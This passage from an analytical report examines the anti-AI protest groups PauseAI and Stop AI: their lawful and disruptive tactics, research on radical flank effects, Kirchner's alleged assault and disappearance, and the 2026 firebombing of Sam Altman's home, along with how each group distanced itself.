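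One case is weak support for a general rule, and this one can be interpreted in several ways. Kirchner had been depressed and was terrified that AI would hurt his sister. His argument with Hall was about money and Stop AI's softer message, not about whether to escalate beyond blockades. Stop AI also enforced its limits by expelling him.

PauseAI also attracted a man later accused of violence, even though it obeys the law. Daniel Moreno-Gama, accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026, had joined the public forums of both groups, though neither gave him a role. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction causes radicalisation. If she is right, obeying the law protects PauseAI less than the group hopes, because PauseAI talks about extinction too.

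Both groups also claim to prevent violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, similarly told Goldman that her group's organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Neither offers evidence beyond common sense. Sizemore could add that a lawful rally may not satisfy somebody who expects to die soon, but a sit-in might. PauseAI could reply that a person who has already been to jail for the cause has less to lose by turning violent.

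A better reason for PauseAI's ban on illegal action is that it is simple to apply. An organiser who forbids anything illegal does not have to decide during a protest whether blocking a car or shouting in somebody's face counts as violence. Some cases are still unclear, such as when police order a lawful crowd to leave, but there are fewer than under a rule that forbids only violence.

### If only one company or country stops

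Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others would carry on even if a blockade stopped OpenAI, and one of them might take the lead. If the American government stopped them all, Chinese companies could continue. Critics raise this objection against any campaign for a halt, but it is particularly awkward for protesters who blockade a single company.

Stop AI plans to win first in the United States, where it says all the leading companies are, and then turn to China and Russia. The *Proposal* says that the group is trying to make contacts in both countries, and would help people there resist their governments peacefully if those governments refused to listen. It adds that "we should be prepared to die" in doing so. This part of the plan relies mostly on hope. The *Proposal* also cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans favoured restricting powerful AI even at the risk of falling behind China. The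 poll suggests that Americans would accept that risk, but their acceptance wouldn't reduce it.

PauseAI Global avoids the problem by demanding a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". The *Theory of Change* cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. It also describes a shortcut, in which PauseAI would lobby the main companies in the chip supply chain and the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI models, and TSMC makes them with ASML's machines. If any of the three paused, so would the industry.

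A treaty would need China's participation. PauseAI points out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that a Communist Party plenum in 2024 called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. It also concedes that Beijing is reportedly preparing a $295 billion network of data centres, and that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. Countries have given up laser weapons and CFCs, but those were worth much less to them than AI is.

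Elmore is more willing than PauseAI Global to see one country stop first. She told The Inside View that the United States was in the lead and would have to slow down to win other countries' confidence. She thought America should pause regardless of what China did, since refusing would only mean trying "to die earlier". Her argument works if AGI is equally deadly no matter who builds it. People who think an American company would build it more safely have reason to disagree, and they are the people a campaign in Washington most needs to persuade.

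If the aim is a treaty, it matters less that OpenAI's rivals would keep working during a blockade, because the protest is meant to reach American voters and officials, who might press their government to negotiate. But anyone who makes this argument gives up the claim that blockades work by stopping the company, and protesters can also reach voters and officials by demonstrating legally on the pavement.

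### Stop AI's turn to City Hall

In April 2026 Sizemore told Goldman that Stop AI was still focused on protesting at AI companies' headquarters. After her conviction in June, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall. She said she and her co-organisers had started to shift their attention there before the court barred her from OpenAI. The vigil at the end of 2025 was also held at City Hall, so the change was gradual.

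Stop AI has not changed its mind about who can ban AGI, but its move from the companies' doors to the steps of City Hall suggests it no longer believes it could very easily stop development at the companies themselves. Kaufmyn also hopes to win over supervisors, one of whom she has known for years. This is ordinary lobbying, and it depends on the personal trust that PauseAI says lawbreaking puts at risk.

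San Francisco's supervisors cannot ban AGI or negotiate with China, but they could pass a resolution and perhaps influence politicians who have more power. That is a modest aim for a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban, though 20 people can pursue it without running out of volunteers.

Nothing Kaufmyn said suggests she now thinks the blockades were wrong. In February 2026 she told Morgan that she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to billionaires "through civil disobedience, a hunger strike, however". The turn may have come as much from a shortage of people as from a change of strategy. By June, Kirchner was missing, Stop AI said it had removed Reichstadter, and Kaufmyn could not go within 20 yards of the door.

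## Whether disruptive protest helps or harms moderate groups

Stop AI's blockades did not stop OpenAI and brought Stop AI few recruits. They could still have helped PauseAI by making lawful protest seem like the sensible alternative, or hurt it by making everyone who wants a halt look like a crank. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Most of the evidence comes from climate and animal rights campaigns, and it is mildly encouraging for moderate groups as long as the public can tell them apart from the radicals.

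### How a radical group could help or hurt

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, attribute the positive effect to contrast. A moderate group looks more reasonable next to activists who throw stones, even though its own tactics haven't changed. Onlookers then find it easier to identify with the moderate group, so they support it more.

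A radical group can also help by drawing attention to the issue. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said they had failed. But according to the Lab's research, the roadblocks made insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win changes in policy.

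Disruptive protest can harm moderate groups through guilt by association. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2022), an online magazine about protest, describes how Extinction Rebellion disrupted a train station in a mainly working-class part of Britain at rush hour. Videos showed activists being dragged off trains and lashing out. The article suggests that the incident may have hurt the whole British climate movement by making its members look like privileged middle-class people.

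The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of radical flank effects in 1984, in a study of donations to American civil rights organisations. He found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones, including Martin Luther King's, became prominent. But historical studies like this cannot easily establish cause and effect. Simpson and colleagues point out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already gaining support.

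### Extreme protest and support for the cause

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested how extreme protest affects the movement that uses it. Their six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a motorway qualified.

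In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. People tended to see extreme protest as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement and made them identify with it less. The changes could be small; in one comparison, average identification was 2.70 after a moderate protest and 2.48 after an extreme one.

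Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments like these make everybody read about the protest. In real life, a disruptive protest usually reaches far more people than a polite one, so it could win more support overall even if it persuades each person less. This only works if hearing about the disruption leaves people more sympathetic than hearing nothing, because if it leaves them less sympathetic, a bigger audience means more lost support. The researchers suggested that a little-known movement might use more extreme tactics at first and become more moderate later. The halt movement was little known when Stop AI began.

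Later studies have found less harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two experiments by Nylund and his colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted property. The disruptive protest put people off the activists, but Nylund found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. In a survey experiment on mass obstruction, Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, similarly found that people disliked the tactics but that their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.

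These results make it less likely that Stop AI's blockades turned people against regulating AI. They do not show whether anyone's opinion of PauseAI improved.

### Experiments with two groups

Willer and Feinberg helped show that extreme protest harms the group that uses it, but they also worked on the best-known evidence that it helps moderate groups. In their 2022 experiments with Simpson, every participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, and always described the second, moderate group the same way.

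In the radical version of one experiment, on animal rights, activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used these tactics and 5.01 when it used peaceful ones. In the other experiment, radical climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other activists used these tactics and 69.3 when they were peaceful.

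Researchers often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and both of these gains are about 0.14. The radical animal rights group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. Its support was 3.94 with peaceful tactics and 2.99 with radical ones, a *d* of about 0.5.

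Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for moderate groups and that radical demands mostly did not. If that applies to AI, Stop AI's chain would have helped PauseAI more than its call for a permanent ban. However, the gain was smaller when the radical group also had radical demands, as Stop AI does. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the other group's demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 when they were radical. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 points with moderate demands and 2.6 with radical ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the pattern could be due to chance.

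Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used invented newspaper articles to test how a violent group affects support for a peaceful one. In their British experiment, the articles described students protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard, a much larger effect (*d* = 0.50).

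The American experiment is closer to the history of PauseAI and Stop AI because its article described an anti-fracking movement that had split over tactics. The peaceful group made no significant gain in support, while the violent group had less support than in a version where both groups were violent.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found practically no effect. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its sample was less conservative and less female than the original. Because the sample was also small, the true effect in such a sample could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. That range makes the original 0.50 look too high but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. An experiment would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

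| Experiment | What the radical group did | Participants | Gain for the moderate group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Blocked traffic and offices, threw blood, sometimes advocated violence | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Damaged property, threw stones at cars | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Harassed people, injured a guard | 485 | 0.50 |
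| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Rioted, destroyed property | 455 | 0.16, not significant |
| Kane, United States | Same as in the British experiment | 127 | 0.03, not significant |

None of these experiments tested a nonviolent blockade by itself. Sitting in front of a door is much milder than throwing stones, so it would probably create less contrast with a moderate group. The experiments also compared a radical second group with a peaceful one, rather than with no second group, so they do not directly show whether PauseAI would be better off without Stop AI.

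Some radical flanks seem to have done harm outside the laboratory. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for protests against austerity, and another in which a Green party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. Riots and sabotage are more like the attack on Sam Altman's home than like a sit-in, so a moderate group might benefit from another group's blockades but be harmed by its violence.

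### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best evidence on a real nonviolent campaign comes from *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people again afterwards. The researchers tested whether people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to think better of Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much more moderate environmental group.

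In an early analysis of the survey data, each additional point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly more identification with Friends of the Earth (0.14 points) and slightly more support for it (0.09 points). The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but awareness of Just Stop Oil explains only part of that rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

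The United Nations climate conference COP27 was held in the same fortnight and probably accounts for some of the rest. The survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests. *Protest movements*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that before-and-after surveys like this are very vulnerable to people giving the answers they think researchers want. Asking about both groups in one survey may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

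Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil did not make people more likely to support climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative, but not statistically significant. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as sceptics became a little less supportive and sympathisers a little more. A moderate group can therefore gain supporters from disruption without its policies becoming more popular. That would be a limited benefit for PauseAI, which wants supporters mainly to get governments to agree to a pause.

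The evidence for a positive effect also comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. Brent Simpson worked on both the 2022 experiments and the M25 study, and his co-authors on the M25 study included Rogers and James Ozden, the critic of the 2020 experiments. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by Social Change Lab, lists among the Lab's funders the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate groups. More independent replications would be welcome, though these ties don't make the findings wrong.

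### Whether the findings apply to AI

Just Stop Oil was already well known before the M25 protests, when about 87% of British adults said they had heard of it. Afterwards 92% said so, though both figures may be too high. No comparable poll was found for PauseAI or Stop AI, but probably few people have heard of Stop AI, since Kaufmyn's trial received little coverage. The threats attributed to Kirchner attracted more attention, but a moderate group would be unlikely to want that kind of publicity.

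People who have heard of one group may not realise that there are two. The names "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" are easier to confuse than Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil, and could be two slogans of the same campaign. The groups also share a cause and a favourite target, and they held a joint protest in February 2024. Reporters have tended to name them together after violent incidents. Simpson and colleagues warn that the positive effect could weaken or reverse if opponents persuade the public that a moderate group and a radical one are the same. They also suggest that a moderate group could strengthen the contrast by openly dissociating itself from the radicals, which the moderate groups in their experiments did not do.

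Stop AI's disruption was also hard to notice, because a locked door at a closed office inconvenienced almost nobody. The group's small numbers were not the main reason, since Just Stop Oil often needed only one or two people on each gantry to hold up traffic on one of Britain's busiest roads. If Stop AI had blocked a motorway, many more people would have heard of it, and most of them would probably have been angry.

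PauseAI could gain from Stop AI's disruptive protests, since new sympathizers can join a chapter or help with its lobbying. Its London march in February 2026 was far larger than its protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people. But Transformer attributes much of the variety in the February crowd to an alliance with Pull the Plug, a new British group, and to wider worries about creative work and the environment. Nothing in its report suggests that people came because of a blockade in San Francisco. PauseAI may also look radical to people who have never considered halting AI, in which case incrementalists could benefit from the contrast instead.

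Stop AI has therefore probably had almost no effect so far on the general public's view of PauseAI. The effect could be larger among politicians, donors and AI researchers, who are more likely to know both groups and how they differ. Haines's civil rights study is more relevant to these audiences than the surveys because it looked at what donors did. But fear of riots in the 1960s may have influenced donors in a way that a few arrests at OpenAI would not.

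### Social Change Lab's research on AI

Social Change Lab has studied AI protest more than most organisations, and it generally favours a mass movement. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, its researchers criticised AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". They thought social movements could put useful pressure on companies and governments. Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from groups with different tactics, but stressed that they shared an overall goal. AI campaigners have no shared goal, since some want a halt and others want better copyright law or fewer data centres.

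In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, the Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local. It gave the example of Robert Williams, a black man from Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. His case became a rallying point for campaigns against facial recognition, but such campaigns had not grown into a movement about AI as a whole.

In March 2026 the Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, to test which ones make people willing to act. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to a LessWrong post about the experiment, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Transformer, which saw new research from the Lab at about the same time, reports that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI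 risk, similarly argues that talking to people directly about existential risk may not be a good way to mobilise them.

These results concern messages rather than blockades, but they bear on the argument that disruption helps by attracting attention. If a blockade makes people think about extinction, it draws attention to the harm least likely to move them to act. Stop AI's newer emphasis on surveillance, weapons and jobs might therefore help the wider movement more than another blockade focused on extinction.

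No known poll or experiment measures how people react to blockades of AI companies or how Stop AI affects PauseAI. In 2023 *Go mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners could learn from European protests against genetically modified crops, noted that there had been no significant research on whether AI protests work. Researchers have since learned more about messages than about tactics. An experiment like Simpson's could fill part of the gap by describing PauseAI to all participants and Stop AI's blockades to only half of them. It could be run twice, once with the groups' real names and once with names that are harder to confuse.

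### The occupation of OpenAI's Washington office

The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington lobbying office in August 2026 came from a different movement. Wilkins reports that more than 30 activists entered the Gallup Building, where the office is located, unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins wrote the next day, before it was clear whether prosecutors would pursue the cases.

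The organisers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI. They described the occupation as one of many actions in more than 20 states that month, all urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". One student organiser, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs, drinking water and the technology industry's influence on elections. She did not mention superintelligence or a halt to AI development in the remarks Wilkins quotes.

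Wilkins's account does not link the occupation to Stop AI. The students could have heard of its blockades in San Francisco, but climate activists had been occupying buildings long before Stop AI existed, so Sunrise did not need that example.

The occupation could still affect PauseAI. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a radical group may change how people see moderate groups in neighbouring movements, though they did not test this. People are less likely to blame PauseAI for Sunrise's actions because the two names are hard to confuse. But Sunrise is associated with climate politics, so its involvement could make it harder for PauseAI US to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

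## How PauseAI kept its distance from Stop AI

Simpson and colleagues suggested that a moderate group could sharpen the contrast with radicals by openly dissociating itself from them. PauseAI has done this with Stop AI, mostly after alarming events. Dissociation can mean refusing to act jointly with another group, rejecting one of its tactics, condemning something a particular person did, or denying any connection at all. A group can condemn a firebombing without taking a position on sit-ins, and two groups that reject each other's tactics can still attend the same march.

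| Kind of distance | What PauseAI did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing joint action | PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, though it held a protest with Kirchner before Stop AI existed | Since Stop AI's founding in 2024 |
| Rejecting a tactic | Elmore ruled out disruption at PauseAI's protests, and PauseAI US later named door-chaining as something its leaders had refused to allow | Early 2024 and November 2025 |
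| Condemning an act | PauseAI US condemned the alleged threat to OpenAI's staff, and PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home | November 2025 and April 2026 |
| Denying a link | PauseAI US called Stop AI completely separate, and PauseAI said that the man accused of the attack had no role in it | November 2025 and April 2026 |

PauseAI does not seem to have publicly condemned any of Stop AI's blockades when they happened. PauseAI US mentioned chained doors nine months after the February 2025 blockade, but only to explain why the two groups had parted. In the same statement, it condemned violence and threats "categorically" but used no such language about blockades. This fits Elmore's statement in early 2024 that disruption was wrong for PauseAI but not in every case.

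### Kirchner's expulsion and the lockdown at OpenAI

Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025, and on 28 October the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined only that year. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. Hall says Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November after an argument about wording, then confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went to the hospital with Hall. Kirchner has not publicly given his side.

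Stop AI expelled Kirchner. It said he had accepted responsibility and agreed to admit publicly what he had done, and that its members were in contact with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November. On Friday morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. A few hours earlier he had posted on social media that he was no longer part of Stop AI. WIRED reports that just before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told employees to stay inside, and to remove their badges and avoid clothing with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

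The lockdown and Kirchner's disappearance are well established, but it is unclear what he intended. According to Goldman, callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said the same day that it knew of no specific threat. Some of the callers may have been Stop AI members, since the group says it told the police about its concerns. But if Stop AI had known of a threat of murder, it would hardly have left that out of its public warning.

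The reports about weapons are just as uncertain. WIRED described a police radio recording that included an allegation that Kirchner might have bought some. Stop AI said it had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. According to Transformer, Stop AI said that Kirchner assaulted a member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, but Stop AI's statement doesn't go that far. Stop AI wrote that the member had refused him money and, after the assault, was afraid he might obtain a weapon. No report mentions criminal charges over the alleged assault or threats.

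Hall spent at least two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area for Kirchner, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, which summarizes a story by the local news site SFGATE. He worried that Kirchner might hurt somebody or come to harm. Members also blamed the disappearance for the loss of their subpoena for Sam Altman, because Kirchner had missed a hearing where the court was to discuss it.

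Kirchner was still missing in June 2026, and no later report says he has been found. Gazetteer SF dates his disappearance to December, but Stop AI's statement puts it in November.

### Two statements about the same emergency

Stop AI and PauseAI US both issued statements within days of the lockdown, and each put some distance between itself and Kirchner. Stop AI called him "one of our members" and did not mention that he had co-founded the group. PauseAI US attributed the threat to an unnamed "individual associated with the organization StopAI", then named Kirchner as one of Stop AI's founders when it explained the split.

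Stop AI's statement is mainly a warning. The group said when members had last heard from Kirchner, what they had found at his home and whom they had told, which could have helped someone who was afraid of meeting him. PauseAI US had no such information and wrote mostly about its own rules. It still accused the companies of putting the whole world at risk, and said its mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

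PauseAI US also disclosed the protest it had held with Kirchner in February 2024. This was sensible, because VentureBeat had covered the protest and Transformer soon mentioned it in a guide to the groups. But PauseAI US called itself the main organiser, which made Kirchner's part sound smaller than it had on PauseAI's event page at the time.

The last lines of Stop AI's statement attracted the most criticism. In them, the group told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It then added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in AI safety write, called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might attack them.

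The criticism is fair. The slogan was probably meant for PauseAI and the AI companies, but it appeared in a paragraph addressed to a man who had allegedly just given up on nonviolence. He could have thought "we" included him and taken the promise never to pause as encouragement.

The line about coming back is easier to defend, because if Kirchner was desperate, it made sense to tell him that he still had a way out. The same commenter objected that Kirchner's work on AI "in any capacity has to be over", and someone else replied that Stop AI presumably meant he had not yet harmed anyone in real life. But Stop AI had just accused him of assaulting a member, so it more likely meant that he had not done anything irreversible.

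PauseAI US wrote that PauseAI "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". The statement covered PauseAI as a whole, although PauseAI US leads only the American organisation. The broader claim is plausible, since Stop AI was a small group in the Bay Area and had little reason to work with a chapter in Europe. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, also distanced PauseAI from Stop AI when a reporter asked about Kirchner. He said that PauseAI's protesters stand in one place and do not keep people from going to work.

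### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. According to WTOP News' *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026), it set an exterior gate on fire but injured nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, of throwing it. They say that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn the building down. Goldman reports that he also tried to shatter its glass doors with a chair.

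Court documents quote Moreno-Gama as writing about "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). WTOP News reports that he also wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. KRDO reports that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, either on the online forum of the podcast The Last Invention or in a similar exchange with its hosts.

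PauseAI says that he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. It says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. According to PauseAI, he attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, and stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them.

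eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the server, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI has not said whether this was the message its moderators flagged. A reader who knows about the attack will find it ominous, but a volunteer trying to get people to a rally could have written the same thing.

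Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. He stopped using its forum several months before the attack, after Stop AI answered his question about violence with a firm yes. Both groups told Goldman or the public that he had never been a member. No report contradicts them, but accounts of what happened on each forum come mainly from the groups themselves.

### The criminal case

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May 2026. Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges* reports eight charges, including attempted arson and the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard at his home. If convicted, he faces 19 years to life in prison, according to WTOP News. Federal prosecutors have brought separate charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm.

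His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. In July, Ward said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it.

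Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. That is weak evidence of a conspiracy, though investigators may know more.

The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. There are no known reports of the hearing's outcome or of him being convicted of anything.

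### Whether obeying the law protected PauseAI

Some commentators linked PauseAI to Moreno-Gama even though the group obeyed the law, calling him a "PauseAI activist". Elmore, who was on her way to lobby Congress, faced questions about him when she landed in Washington. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared". Measured by time, he had more to do with PauseAI than with Stop AI, the group that broke the law, since he spent two years on PauseAI's server and seems to have left Stop AI's forum almost at once.

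This probably has little to do with either group's tactics. PauseAI is larger and wants to be open to everyone, so more people pass through its server, including some it does not want there. Its rule against lawbreaking covers how volunteers behave at protests and cannot control who joins a public chat.

When reporters asked about him, both groups also pointed to how they had enforced the same rule, a ban on talk of violence. PauseAI cited its moderators' warning, and Stop AI cited its firm "yes". PauseAI's stricter rule against sit-ins and blockades was not relevant.

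PauseAI did avoid some questions by staying within the law. Goldman writes that the attack renewed scrutiny of Stop AI's direct actions against OpenAI, and Stop AI also had to explain what had become of its founders. PauseAI had no arrests to explain. People who looked closely at the two groups could see this difference, but a Discord screenshot alone did not show it.

Elmore also said that the messages were on a global server, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that the suspect had gone no further towards joining. The distinction is reasonable, but it distances PauseAI US from the rest of PauseAI as well as from the suspect, and the public could not be expected to know that the two groups were separate.

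### Blaming the talk of extinction

Some critics think the groups' tactics matter less than their message. After the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Techdirt had already described Kirchner's case as a wake-up call about "doomer rhetoric", meaning talk of AI destroying humanity.

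Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the argument in most detail to Goldman. She pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". She thinks this kind of message can radicalise young and anxious people even when nobody tells them to hurt anyone, and that the people spreading it share responsibility for the result.

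Moreno-Gama's post about midnight resembles the film's title, but midnight is a common image for catastrophe, and there is no evidence that he saw the film. His writings show that he feared extinction, as Kirchner did, but they don't show that either man would have been peaceful if he had never heard of the danger. The account of psychosis given by Moreno-Gama's lawyer only partly answers Weiss-Blatt, because she worries most about vulnerable people.

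Many others besides PauseAI and Stop AI have also given this warning, including Altman, who signed a statement about the risk of extinction. If warning people makes someone partly responsible for an attack, Altman would be partly responsible for the attack aimed at him, which is hard to accept. Weiss-Blatt could reply that repeating the warning to anxious activists for years is different from signing one sentence.

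If AI poses no serious risk of extinction, even a small chance of provoking violence is a good reason to stop saying that it does. But if the risk is real, keeping quiet could be far more dangerous, and it makes sense to warn people carefully and give them something lawful to do. PauseAI takes the second view, and called the attempts to use the attack against it "as opportunistic as it is wrong".

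Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, defended the groups on different grounds. He told Goldman that people who want to destroy technology by force are clearly different from people who want regulation or a pause, though it is easy to conflate the two. He said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He compared them with the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery, and warned that ignoring today's concerns could also feed resentment.

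Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt are partly addressing different questions. He defends the groups' right to exist and be heard, while she criticises what they say, so one could agree with both. His distinction helps Stop AI as much as PauseAI, because he separates groups by whether they use violence, not by whether they obey the law. Elmore expects the public to learn to tell the groups apart as it understands the subject better. That may happen, but in April 2026 even an article explaining the difference had to introduce them as two groups with similar names.

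### The "Stop the AI Race" march

In March 2026, members of both groups joined a local march called "Stop the AI Race". A few weeks later, Sizemore told Goldman that Stop AI had taken part. The presence of both groups' members at the march seems at first to conflict with PauseAI US's claim that PauseAI does not work with Stop AI.

The march probably doesn't contradict PauseAI US's claim that it does not work with Stop AI. PauseAI US used the word "collaborated" for its February 2024 protest with Kirchner. By that standard, working with Stop AI means planning, promoting or running something jointly, and Goldman does not report that the two groups did any of this for the march. Individual members can also attend a public event without committing their organisation. If the two groups did agree on speakers or share the stewarding, the claim would be much harder to defend.

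A stricter rule, barring PauseAI's members from anything Stop AI attended, would be difficult to follow because Stop AI could exclude them from every march by sending a few people. PauseAI might reasonably decide that a peaceful protest for roughly what it wants is worth joining, whoever else is there.

The march may still have blurred the difference between PauseAI US and Stop AI, which PauseAI US had been trying to explain since November. Onlookers could not tell which marchers had signed an agreement to obey the law, and the event's name contained the words "Stop" and "AI". PauseAI US could clarify its position by saying whether "does not work with" rules out sharing platforms as well as organising jointly.

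### Reichstadter's return

Stop AI has also tried to distance itself from its founders Reichstadter and Kirchner. On 14 April 2026, four days after the attack on Altman's home, it wrote on X that both had been removed in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter left in August, three months before Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall, and no report accuses Reichstadter of violence, though readers of the post could easily assume that both men left for similar reasons.

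Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (UnHerd, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Reichstadter left Stop AI rather than being removed and "still maintains ties" with it. Then in June he spoke at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF called him arguably the most radical and best-known activist "currently affiliated" with the group.

He most likely lost his position in the organisation but remained an ally, or had become one again by June. Stop AI had reason to stress his removal in April, when reporters were asking whether it attracted dangerous people. By June it needed supporters on the steps of City Hall, and he had been arrested for the same blockade as Kaufmyn. Neither the post nor the press conference proves that he was a formal member at the time.

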